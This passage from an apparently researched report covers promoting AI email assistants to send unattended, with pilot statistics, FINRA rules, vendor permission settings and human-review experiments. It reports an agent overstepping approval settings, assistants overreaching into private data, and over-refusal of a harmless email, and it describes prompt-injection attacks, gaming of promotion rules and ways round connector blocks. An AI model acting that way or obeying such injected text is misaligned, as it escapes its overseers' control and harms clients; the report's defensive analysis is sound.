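- 300 clean drafts support a bound of about 1%.
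- 3,000 clean drafts support a bound of about 0.1%.

After 300 perfect drafts, the firm still cannot rule out an error rate of nearly one in 100. If one of the 300 contains an error, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 1.6%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 4,700 drafts in total, with no second error.

These figures also depend on the reviewer catching every error. If she catches only half, 3,000 apparently clean drafts support an upper bound on the error rate of 0.2%, not 0.1%. The firm can estimate the share she catches by planting errors in drafts, provided that its software stops those drafts from being sent. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If she catches 10 of 20 planted errors, the 95% interval for her detection rate runs from about 27% to 73%. At 27%, 3,000 apparently clean drafts support a bound of only about 0.4%.

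Even a large pilot can fail to reveal a fault. If an error occurs on average once in 2,000 drafts, a pilot of 4,000 has about a 14% chance of containing none. If the reviewer notices only half the errors, the chance that she finds none rises to about 37%.

How low the bound needs to be depends on L, the cost of a bad message, and *r*, the cost of a review. Showing that review no longer pays for itself takes about 3 × L/*r* clean reviews, or slightly fewer when the ratio is small:

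| Cost of a bad message | Cost of each review | Clean reviews needed |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $0.50 | 11 |
| $500 | $0.50 | About 3,000 |
| $50,000 | $15 | About 10,000 |

The assistant could qualify to confirm appointments in a day or two. At 40 drafts per working day, 3,000 drafts would take 75 working days. If a bad settlement offer costs $50,000, the assistant would need 10,000 clean reviews, which would take almost a century at two offers a week. The firm therefore has good reason to set a permanent ceiling for settlement offers instead of a target the assistant can't realistically reach.

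The table shows when review is no longer worthwhile, but not whether that is because the assistant is accurate or because the reviewer is careless. A reviewer who notices nothing will produce a clean record, so the firm needs the planted errors before it can treat such a record as evidence that the assistant is accurate.

### Rare cases and hostile messages

The calculations treat each draft as a separate test, but 300 confirmations written from one template are closer to one test repeated 300 times. An assistant that mishandles the change to summer time may go months without an error and then get every confirmation wrong that weekend.

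The drafts in the pilot also have to resemble the mail that comes later. Suppose one message in 1,000 involves a court order that overrides an earlier letter, and the assistant gets 10% of those wrong. A pilot of 3,000 drafts would contain about three such cases, and the assistant would have a 73% chance of getting all three right. The firm would learn much more by testing the assistant on 50 questions of this kind, each with a known answer.

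Hostile messages are harder to assess because the assistant has no stable error rate on them. An attacker can try different wording until something works and then use it repeatedly. If nobody attacked the mailbox during the pilot, 3,000 clean drafts show almost nothing about how the assistant would respond to an attack. An attacker who knows the promotion rule could also send easy, harmless enquiries for months to help the assistant qualify.

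A fixed ceiling on permissions limits the damage from this tactic. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes a ceiling that only new permission from the user can raise, however good the assistant's track record. The paper explains that a test of past performance cannot serve as a security control if the agent can manufacture the evidence. For the same reason, the software should ignore the assistant's own reports of success, and the firm should judge the assistant by its sent messages, client complaints and the results of attacks by the firm's own testers.

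### When the model changes

An assistant's past record is weaker evidence after a change to a new model version, though some of it may still apply. According to Shajari, the firm can reduce the assistant's authority until it has new evidence, keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies, or keep them all if the original evaluation explicitly covered this sort of change. In one of the simulated trading tests, the system reduced the model's authority after a less-assessed model replaced the original.

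*Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding assistants, offers a way to choose between these responses. Its system reruns earlier tests after a model upgrade and automatically demotes the assistant if the upgrade pushes a measure of its work past a limit. An email version could test the new model on several hundred old enquiries with known correct answers before giving it the old model's permissions. This would catch familiar mistakes but could miss new ones.

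Resetting everything whenever the model changes would keep the assistant under supervision most of the time. If the firm requires 3,000 clean drafts and handles 40 a day, the assistant needs 15 weeks to qualify for promotion. If its maker replaces the model every four months, the assistant would work unattended for only two or three weeks before starting again. A sensible compromise is to test the new model on old cases for confirmations with fixed wording and to require a new record for free-text replies.

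Either approach requires the firm to know when the model has changed. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, treats this as part of ordinary monitoring. According to Goodwin (2026), its guidance mentions tracking model versions, logging prompts and outputs, and having people validate the results.

### Rules that require approval whatever the record

FINRA's communications rule can also limit an assistant's permissions, however clean its record. FINRA's *Communications with the Public* explains that Rule 2210 divides written messages into correspondence, retail communications and institutional communications. A message becomes a retail communication if it reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), a registered principal (a supervisor with the required qualification) must approve each retail communication before use. Exceptions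 include messages that make no investment recommendation and do not promote a product or service.

A message's regulatory category can change with the number of people who receive it, even if the wording stays the same. Bloomberg Tax's *FINRA Reminds Financial Firms How AI Use Poses Significant Risks* says that a single exchange between an investor and a chatbot is probably correspondence, which firms can supervise more flexibly. A standard answer that reaches more than 25 retail investors in a month is probably a retail communication. An assistant that recommends a fund would need advance approval if it sent the same answer to that many investors, even after thousands of accurate replies. One that only confirms appointments would probably be exempt.

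To enforce this rule, a brokerage firm's software has to count how many investors receive substantially the same message across separate emails, and hold the message for approval before the count passes the limit. A fixed template makes this easier, and the firm could ask a principal to approve the template before the assistant starts using it.

FINRA has proposed replacing the automatic requirement for advance approval of communications with an approach based on the risk of each communication (Mayer Brown, 2026). Firms would write their own procedures for deciding what still needs approval. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Seeks Comment on Making Communication Rules Principles-Based* gives communications about complex products as an example. Comments are due by 11 September 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026).

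In a comment on the proposal, Sarthak Gupta, who works in financial model risk, argues that when a model drafts ten thousand messages, "reviewing any one of them is theater." Gupta wants firms to demonstrate control over the system that produces the messages. The criticism is fair if spot checks are the only safeguard, but a supervisor who reads a particular recommendation can still stop it from reaching a client. The proposal also would not give firms general permission to let assistants send messages unattended. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda* reports that FINRA listed agents that act without human sign-off among its concerns in its 2026 oversight report. If FINRA adopts the change, a firm could still require approval for every investment recommendation, but it would have to set that limit itself.

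## What current products and administrator settings allow

Whether a firm can apply a rule for promoting an assistant depends on the controls in the products it buys. In 2026, several well-known assistants gained the ability to send email, and their makers added settings to limit it. The makers' documents are the best record of which settings exist, but they don't show how organisations use those settings or how well the settings work.

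### From drafting to sending in 2026

When Anthropic first connected Claude to Gmail in 2025, the assistant could read mail but not send it, according to Digital Watch's *Claude can now read your Gmail and Docs*. By early summer 2026 it could also create drafts, and in August it became able to send mail, as Android Authority's *Claude can now do almost anything you want in Gmail* (2026) reported on 19 August. 9to5Google pointed out that users can now have Claude write and send a reply "sight-unseen".

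Claude could already send from Outlook by then, because Anthropic had added drafting and sending tools to its Microsoft 365 connector on 7 July, according to its *Release notes*.

Anthropic still has an outdated setup page that describes the Gmail connector as read-only and says Claude cannot create or send email. Its newer help page lists sending, replying and forwarding among the connector's features, which matches the August news reports. An administrator who relied on the older page could approve the connector for a whole firm without realising that it can send email.

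Google made a similar change the same week. Its Workspace Studio lets people build automations, called flows, without writing code. A flow might watch a mailbox for new enquiries and draft a reply to each. At first, flows could draft emails but not send them. On 17 August, Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026) announced that flows could now send emails too.

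Google began releasing the administrator settings on 17 August, before the new sending features, but the settings could take three days to reach an organisation. Users on Google's faster release schedule started getting the features on 20 August, so some administrators may have had no time to set limits first. Administrators on the slower schedule had about two weeks.

Microsoft's Copilot Chat and Copilot Cowork can both draft emails, but only Cowork can send them. If a user asks Copilot Chat on her phone to write an email, an Outlook draft appears inside the chat, and she opens it in Outlook to edit and send it. Microsoft (2026) scheduled that feature for release between mid-August and mid-September. Cowork, an agent that carries out longer tasks across Microsoft 365, can send the email itself once she approves it.

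### What happens if nobody changes the settings

By default, Claude asks for approval before it sends, replies to or forwards a message, except in Auto mode. In that mode, actions go ahead if they pass an automated check. If the check blocks an action as risky, Claude looks for another way to do the task.

This exception became much more important on 22 October. Anthropic announced that day, in an update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), that Auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before it became the default for their organisations.

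In September, a lawyer on a Team plan who had never changed the settings would have seen Claude's reply to her client before it went out. By November, given the same request in a new session, Claude could send the reply without showing it to her. It had moved from send with approval to unattended sending for reasons unrelated to its record in her mailbox.

She can get the prompt back by switching to Manual mode or, where the option is available, by setting the sending tools to "Always ask". The owner of a Team or Enterprise account can also require approval for everyone, and Auto mode does not override that requirement. Similarly, no mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, automatically approves a connector tool that the organisation has set to "ask".

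A firm should make that choice deliberately, because Anthropic's published test results for Auto mode cover only Claude Code. They don't show how often the check would stop an email with the wrong court date.

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for longer office tasks and is separate from Microsoft's product. According to Anthropic, new tasks start in automatic approval by default on Pro, Max and Team plans, but not on Enterprise plans. Another setting, off by default, lets members permanently approve connector tools that make changes. While it is off, they approve those tools for each task. A task can involve several emails, so this may give the lawyer less control than a prompt for every message.

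Microsoft's Cowork asks before it sends a message, showing a preview with a "Send" button. A menu beside the button offers "Always allow", which skips later prompts for similar actions in the same conversation. Microsoft's *Application card* says the approval system "ensures no irreversible action is taken without explicit human consent". That overstates the protection, because a user who chooses "Always allow" consents to a type of action and may never see the next message. Limiting this permission to one conversation is still a useful safeguard, since a careless click doesn't affect new conversations.

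Cowork can also run tasks on a schedule. Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* says that the user approves the schedule before it starts, but it doesn't say whether that approval covers emails the task sends later. A firm should test this with a harmless message before it schedules messages to clients.

In Workspace Studio, an administrator can require the user's confirmation before a flow shares data outside the organisation, including by email. This setting suits a law firm, since most of the messages that could do the firm serious harm go to people outside it. But a flow could still send a colleague the wrong date, which the colleague might then pass on to the client.

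For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026), two researchers at the University of Washington, tested five commercial agents, including ChatGPT, in late May and early June. In ordinary chat, ChatGPT asked the user to approve every action that its permissions covered, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. In agent mode, where ChatGPT operates a remote web browser, they found no permission settings, and it used Gmail without asking. A firm that checks only the permissions of connected apps could therefore miss what ChatGPT can do through the browser. OpenAI may have changed either mode since June.

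Drafting features often arrive switched on:

- In July, Google (2026) gave Gmail users a way to revise AI-written drafts by typing further instructions. It was on by default wherever an organisation had already enabled Gemini in Gmail and let Google's Workspace Intelligence feature use Gmail data.
- Copilot Chat's mobile drafts are also on by default, and administrators do not have to configure anything.
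- The preview of Microsoft's Cowork, which could send after approval, was on by default for eligible organisations outside the European Union. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier* (2026) explains that organisations in the EU had to enable it because of rules on where their data may go.

Claude's Outlook connector is more restrictive. It can read messages but cannot draft or send them until an administrator of the firm's Microsoft account consents to the wider permissions and an administrator of its Claude account enables the new tools.

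### Keeping a group at draft-only

Claude has the most precise controls for granting email permissions in stages. The directory page for Anthropic's Gmail connector, *Gmail*, lists `create_draft` separately from `send_message`, `reply` and `forward`, so an administrator can allow the first tool and block the other three. Blocking only `send_message` would still let Claude reply to clients.

On a Team plan, these limits apply to the whole organisation. Anthropic's example is letting Claude search and summarise email but not send it. Individual users can't override the restriction. Since 28 May 2026, Enterprise customers have also been able to set limits for particular groups. Each tool can be set to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked".

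A law firm could use them like this:

| Tools | Whole firm | Trainees | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| `create_draft` | Always allow | Always allow | Always allow |
| `send_message`, `reply`, `forward` | Needs approval | Blocked | Always allow |

When the firm's setting and a group's setting differ, the stricter one applies. Trainees can only draft. Partners can send, but only after approving each message, because the firm-wide setting is stricter than their group's.

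When a member belongs to more than one group, Anthropic applies the most permissive of the groups' settings for each tool. For example, if the partners' group can send messages with approval, a trainee added to that group to share a document library also gains that permission. Administrators can check for this on a screen that shows a member's combined permissions and where each one came from.

Group limits also apply only to people whose account role is "Custom". Owners and ordinary users with built-in roles are subject only to the firm-wide settings. To stop everyone from sending, including the managing partner who owns the account, the firm has to block the three tools for the whole organisation.

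Claude can reach a mailbox by other routes even when a connector is blocked. Anthropic's limits do not cover a connector that a member runs on her own computer. Anthropic's Chrome extension can act on web pages for the user, so it might be able to press "Send" in Gmail. In one of the extension's modes, Claude never stops for approval and no automated check reviews its actions. An Enterprise administrator who wants a group to stay at draft-only should therefore restrict the extension as well.

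In Workspace Studio, administrators can disable particular types of step, so a firm should be able to keep the drafting step and disable the sending one. Google's announcement does not mention different settings for different groups, so a firm should check whether they are possible before planning a pilot that depends on them.

Studio also has data-loss rules, which stop certain information from leaving an organisation. They can block a flow or require a person to review it, depending on where its data came from, which data it uses and who can see the result. For example, a firm could hold any flow that copies text from a confidential settlement file into an email to an outsider. The same rules would probably allow an email that gives a client the wrong deadline, because she is entitled to know when her response is due.

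Google offers these rules on its Enterprise Standard and Plus plans and on some education and specialist plans, but not on its Business plans. A small firm is more likely to have a Business plan, so it may have to rely on disabled steps and approval prompts.

Microsoft's documentation for Cowork describes much coarser controls. In the March preview, administrators could control access to Cowork through enrolment in the preview programme and permission to use Microsoft's agents and Anthropic's models. None of these settings separates drafting from sending, even though Microsoft does separate the two for outside programs that connect to a mailbox.

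A firm can approximate draft-only access by withholding Cowork from a group and giving the group only Copilot Chat, where the user sends each message from Outlook. The group would also lose Cowork's help with documents, meetings and research. A setting that removed only the sending tool would take away much less.

### Records, revocation and Google's February deadline

When an assistant sends a bad message, the firm needs to identify what sent it and stop it from sending more. In Workspace Studio, the record of each email includes the flow's identifier and details of its owner. An administrator can go directly from that record to a page for suspending all flows or withdrawing one flow's access to a particular service. When Google announced these tools, they covered only flows created after the release, so a firm with older flows would have had to rebuild them or monitor them separately.

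Google can also label a flow's actions with the flow's name instead of presenting them as the owner's. This setting is in beta and is on by default for new flows. If the client can see the label, she can at least tell that an automation sent the email.

According to Help Net Security, Google's new controls of 25 November require each outside agent, such as Claude, to identify itself differently from an ordinary app. Administrators can audit an agent's activity and revoke its access, and Google plans to give users the same tools. It also plans approvals that expire and a way to block agents from particular emails, but neither was ready in November.

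Until 1 February 2027, agents can avoid Google's confirmation step for sending email by using its older interface. From then on, they will have to connect through Google's new servers or its command-line tool, though ordinary apps can keep using the older interface. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the new servers check requests against data-loss rules and reject programs that have not registered as agents.

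Auto mode may also be more limited after the deadline. If the new rule covers Claude's Gmail connector, a setting in Claude should not be able to remove a confirmation that Google requires. The lawyer might then have to go back to approving Claude's replies, even in Auto mode.

Google's new terms for AI tools would make the reading stage easier to undo. Suppliers must not store raw Workspace data permanently or use it to train models, and they must delete a user's data when the user disconnects their tool. If Google enforces these terms, mail that Claude has retrieved should no longer remain in old chats after a user disconnects it.

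A user can revoke Claude's access in either Claude's settings or their Google account, and an owner can disable the connector for everyone. Changes to a group's role may take 15 minutes to apply. For record-keeping, Anthropic offers a Compliance API that lets outside security and compliance tools monitor how an organisation uses Claude.

The records described in Microsoft's user guide are mainly for the person using Cowork. She can see each step in the conversation, and a side panel lists the actions she has approved. She can also pause or cancel the task, but this helps only if she notices the problem before the email is sent.

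The table gives the latest date for which there is evidence on each product. A dash means the point is unclear from the supplier's document or the researchers' test.

| Product | Rights | Approval before sending | Administrator's control | Records | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Gmail, November 2026 | Read, draft, send | User in Manual mode; automated check in Auto mode | Draft-only for everyone (Team) or by group (Enterprise) | Compliance API | User disconnects it or owner disables it |
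| Workspace Studio, August 2026 | Read, draft, send | Administrator can require it for external email | Can disable types of step; data-loss rules on some plans | Flow and owner | Suspend flows or withdraw one flow's access |
| Outside agents on Google's servers, November 2026 | Read, draft, send | Required | Blocks that users can't override; data-loss rules | Agent activity | Administrator revokes access |
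| Copilot Chat on mobile, August 2026 | Draft | User sends from Outlook | — | — | — |
| Microsoft's Cowork, June 2026 | Read, draft, send | Required until user chooses "Always allow" | On or off | Steps and approvals in the conversation | Standing approvals end with the conversation |
| ChatGPT chat mode, June 2026 | Read, draft, send | Required for every action | — | — | — |
| ChatGPT agent mode, June 2026 | Whatever its browser can reach | No settings found | — | — | — |

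### What happened when researchers tested the settings

Michael and Roesner tried the settings themselves, which makes their tests a useful check on these descriptions. They created new accounts, connected a Gmail address made for the tests and asked the chatbots to draft and send email. They repeated the requests under each available setting, then revoked the permission and tried again.

The researchers' most important result concerns Claude's "Needs approval" setting, which Anthropic says requires members to confirm every use of a tool. With the setting on, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the request as needing no approval. The researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. When they asked Claude why it had done this, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. That answer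 is weak evidence of the cause, since a language model can give a plausible but wrong explanation of its behaviour.

An unsent draft does little harm. The tests took place before Claude could send from Gmail, so they do not show that it would also send an email without asking under the same setting. A firm that keeps its partners at send with approval depends on that setting, so it should first ask Claude to send several messages to a test address and check that a prompt appears every time. For trainees, "Blocked" is safer because it removes the sending tools.

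The researchers also could find no way within Claude Cowork to revoke a session's permission to read or delete files in a folder once a user had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session still had it when the user returned to it. This test involved files, not email, but it is a good reason to check old sessions as well as new ones after revoking any permission.

An automated check can also add restrictions. ChatGPT refused to send a test email that began "Ignore all previous instructions", citing OpenAI's safety checks, even though the researchers had asked it to. Blocking a harmless message is annoying, but for a law firm it is usually less serious than sending a harmful one.

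Michael and Roesner compared the products with 21 proposed permission systems, most of them from academic papers. Twelve of the proposals enforce permissions through ordinary software or a person's decision rather than a language model. The products mostly gave users a choice between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer they could not control in much detail. The products did better than the proposals at letting users change or revoke a permission later, which only six of the 21 proposals clearly allow.

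For email, the clearest gap between the proposals and the commercial agents is in the rules users can write. Two of the proposals let users combine conditions into rules, and another lets them write their own code. The commercial agents that had permission settings offered a short fixed list of options, such as allow, ask or block. Claude's settings apply to the `reply` tool as a whole, so a firm cannot use them to automate appointment confirmations while holding replies about deadlines for a lawyer to review.

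## Experiments on how well people check drafts and approve actions

An approval prompt protects a client only if the person reading it notices what is wrong. Several calculations above are based on a reviewer who catches half of the assistant's errors, and in several recent experiments people did worse than that. But few of those experiments involved messages, and the others were in coding, radiology and web research, where people check different things.

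### Doctors reviewing replies to patients

According to TechTarget, Chen and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, concluded in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2024 that AI drafts could reduce clinicians' workload, but only if a clinician reviewed each reply before it was sent. A year later, Biro and colleagues tested that safeguard by asking 20 primary-care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-written replies to patients, four of which contained serious errors.

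Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-generated drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Each error got past at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Yet 90% said afterwards that they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

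Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least four doctors must have edited each faulty draft and left the mistake in it. A firm that counted every edited draft as checked would have been wrong about at least a fifth of the doctors.

The simulation was small, and no real patients were waiting for replies. It also had no comparison group of doctors writing replies without AI drafts. A rushed doctor might miss the child's ketoacidosis even without an AI draft, so the results show how often errors got past review but not how many of them the AI caused.

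A radiology experiment shows more clearly how much a wrong suggestion matters. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A senior partner may therefore be a better reviewer than a trainee but still miss many errors.

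Doctors in live pilots seem warier than those in the simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, reports that clinicians in real clinics used few of the drafts and edited nearly all the ones they used. Unlike Biro's doctors, who had to deal with every draft, they could ignore one that looked poor. But as the simulation showed, editing a draft doesn't mean that a doctor has found its errors.

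Careful editing can also use up the time that AI drafts save. Researchers at Dartmouth compared AI-generated replies with real ones, using 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer editing such drafts than they would writing the replies themselves. A law firm could check this by timing its lawyers as they edit a few dozen AI drafts and write a few dozen replies from scratch.

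### Hidden mistakes in finished code

Programmers face a similar problem when an agent hands them code that runs but does the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew some Python six tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two it failed an automatic check, with a comment explaining the fault, and in the remaining two it passed the check but broke one of the task's requirements. Those hidden defects are most like a fluent email with the wrong date, since nothing on the screen suggests a problem.

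Participants resolved 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. They rated their certainty at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 they missed. Average confidence was almost as high for missed defects as for resolved ones. Asking the lawyer whether she is sure about a draft would therefore reveal little about whether it is right.

Asking how thoroughly she checked it might be more useful. Participants rated their own thoroughness at 4.14 out of 5 on average when they resolved a hidden defect and 3.49 when they missed it. However, some people routinely rated themselves higher than others did without checking more carefully, so a rating was informative only when compared with the same person's ratings on other tasks.

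Beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers resolved 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If this also holds for legal work, a firm should choose reviewers for their knowledge of deadlines rather than how often they use the assistant.

The success rate also ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Reviewers catch some kinds of mistakes more often than others. A firm that plants errors to test its lawyers should plant wrong deadlines if those are what it fears, because lawyers who are good at catching misspelled names may still miss wrong dates.

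### The experiment with 1,053 testers

The largest experiment on approval prompts also concerns coding. In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison between people and the automated check in Claude Code's Auto mode. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it was measuring. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

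The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only six that testers had blocked, so combining the two would have blocked 943.

These results also provide the main experimental evidence of approval fatigue, the decline in attention to approval prompts as a person sees more of them. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Since each tester saw just one planted command, these figures compare different people. Someone who clicks quickly will reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, so the later group may have contained more careless testers from the start. Anthropic's article does not explain how the vendor chose when each planted command would appear. Choosing the position at random, and counting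 testers who never reached it, would have made the result much stronger.

Users' accounts support the same conclusion. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports about AI agents and files. It attributes 80 of them partly to users who had let the agent act without asking, and 31 partly to prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. These reports cannot show how common the problem is, because they come from people who had something to report. But they suggest that prompts can fail because people are tired of reading them or because people could never understand them.

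Anthropic had a commercial interest in the comparison. It makes both the prompts and the check, and it published the figures to explain why it was making Auto mode the default. The experiment also doesn't show how many harmless commands the check would have stopped. Without that number, the 89% figure is hard to judge, because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. In a separate test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built attacks to defeat the check. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

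The testers also had little at stake. A programmer whose own work is at risk might read more carefully, but she might also be more tired and more used to the prompts.

An email can be harder to judge than a dangerous command. An expert can often recognise a dangerous command from its text, whereas "28 March" looks wrong only to someone who knows about the February order. But an email is also easier to judge in that the lawyer can read it in plain English and may know the client's case well. The experiment is good evidence that people approve dangerous coding commands under these conditions, but it cannot be used to estimate how often she would catch a bad email.

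### An inbox assistant that does too much

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a test much closer to ordinary office work. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, calendar and travel tasks. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

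One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They allowed 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the unrequested ones. They were clearly reading the prompts, since they distinguished between the two kinds of action, but they still let the assistant do much more than the task required.

Some of those approvals may have been sensible. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. Excluding that call, the group approved 32% of the unrequested actions. But 12 people let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages. Nothing real was at stake, so people may have been more relaxed than they would be with their own mail.

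Biro's test measured whether doctors noticed that a reply was wrong, while Yan's measured whether participants noticed that the assistant was doing something it should not do. A lawyer approving an email has to check for both problems, because an accurate message can still go to someone who should not receive it.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested 80 volunteers on this problem. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report and ask to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless unless the reviewer knows what went into the file. With a conventional approval prompt, volunteers approved 55% of requests that broke the user's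 restrictions.

Errors were far more common in most of these experiments than they should be in a usable email assistant:

| Experiment | What people reviewed | How common the bad items were | Share of bad items people let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Replies to patients | 4 of 18 | About 67% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code with hidden defects | 2 of 6 | 61% |
| Yan, every action prompted | Everyday assistant actions | 7 of 18 | 40% |
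| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | Office agent's requests | 6 of 12 | 55% |
| Anthropic | Coding commands | 1 per session | 86% |

The worst result in the table comes from the experiment with the rarest errors, but the tasks differ too much for this to prove that rare errors are harder to catch. Both Biro's team and Hossain's did expect attention to fall when most items are harmless. If an assistant gets 1% of its drafts wrong, the lawyer could well catch a smaller share of the errors than Biro's doctors did, since roughly one in five of their drafts contained an error.

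### Trust after a mistake people notice

When the lawyer does catch an error, she may trust the assistant less, but that doesn't necessarily make her more likely to catch the next one. She could stop using a helpful assistant after one wrong date, or keep using it and check no more carefully than before.

The best-known research on this reaction used statistical forecasting models rather than language models. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. People who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. In a 2018 follow-up, the same researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly.

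This may help to explain why people like draft-only assistants. The lawyer can change any word of a draft, so she may accept drafts from an assistant that she would never let send messages alone. Being able to edit the output makes people more willing to use it, but they don't necessarily edit the right parts. The doctors in Biro's study could change anything, but they left most of the errors uncorrected.

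For AI agents, the closest evidence concerns permission to use personal data. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 203 people each made 20 permission decisions in scenarios involving an imaginary personal assistant. The assistant requested only the data it needed in 15 of these decisions, and also requested data it did not need in the other five. When the requests were correct, 82.8% of participants chose "always share" at least once and 68% chose "never share" at least once. When the requests included unneeded data, these shares were 74.4% and 78.8%.

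People seem to have become more cautious when the assistant overreached, but the study did not measure their trust before and after a mistake. They also had only five chances to choose "always share" in the faulty scenarios, compared with 15 in the correct ones, which could explain some of the difference.

Whether participants recognised the mistake mattered more. Before deciding on permissions, they had selected the data they thought the assistant would need. They refused to share an item 62.5% of the time when they had correctly judged it unnecessary, but shared it about 78% of the time when they had wrongly judged it necessary. Users lose trust in an assistant when they notice its mistakes, so they can trust it too much if its errors are hard to spot.

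In a coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, seeing the agent make a mistake may have improved checking only briefly. Overall, participants caught about 40% of hidden defects whether or not they had already seen the agent fail. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 results came from just six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the drop is real, a lawyer who finds a wrong date in one draft may read the next draft closely but soon go back to skimming.

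Feedback may have had a more lasting effect. Halfway through the session, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had turned out. The detection rate rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, while average confidence on those tasks barely fell, from 4.17 to 4.09. Every participant received the feedback, so practice could explain the improvement instead.

### What a better review screen can do

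Hossain and colleagues tested four screens, each with a different group of 20 people. The first showed a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original restriction and a complete log of what the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but connected them in a statement of the consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would now go to the auditor.

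| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further. After statistical adjustment, its estimated benefit over the full log was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The researchers did not preregister their analysis, and they recruited unpaid volunteers through social media.

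The best screen took about 17 seconds longer than the simplest. At $300 an hour, that is about $1.40 of the lawyer's time. People also found both detailed screens more demanding, and nobody has shown that they would keep reading them after several hundred messages.

A consequence statement can only include what the system has recorded. The lawyer's statement might show that the assistant took "28 March" from a letter dated January, which could prompt her to look for something newer, but it could not mention a February order that the assistant never opened. Hossain and colleagues also deliberately used only correct statements in their user study. In a separate test, their monitoring software identified 89% of violations, so real reviewers would sometimes see a reassuring screen for a dangerous request. The researchers recommend testing whether people notice a wrong summary, but they have not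 yet done so.

Links to sources are another common suggestion. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested them on Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that browses the web for its user. They first watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use the existing screen, which listed every step. People and agent together got the wrong result in 16 of 31 attempts at tasks chosen because they sometimes caused errors. In one attempt, the participant believed a log entry showing that the agent had added three items to a food order, when the basket contained only two.

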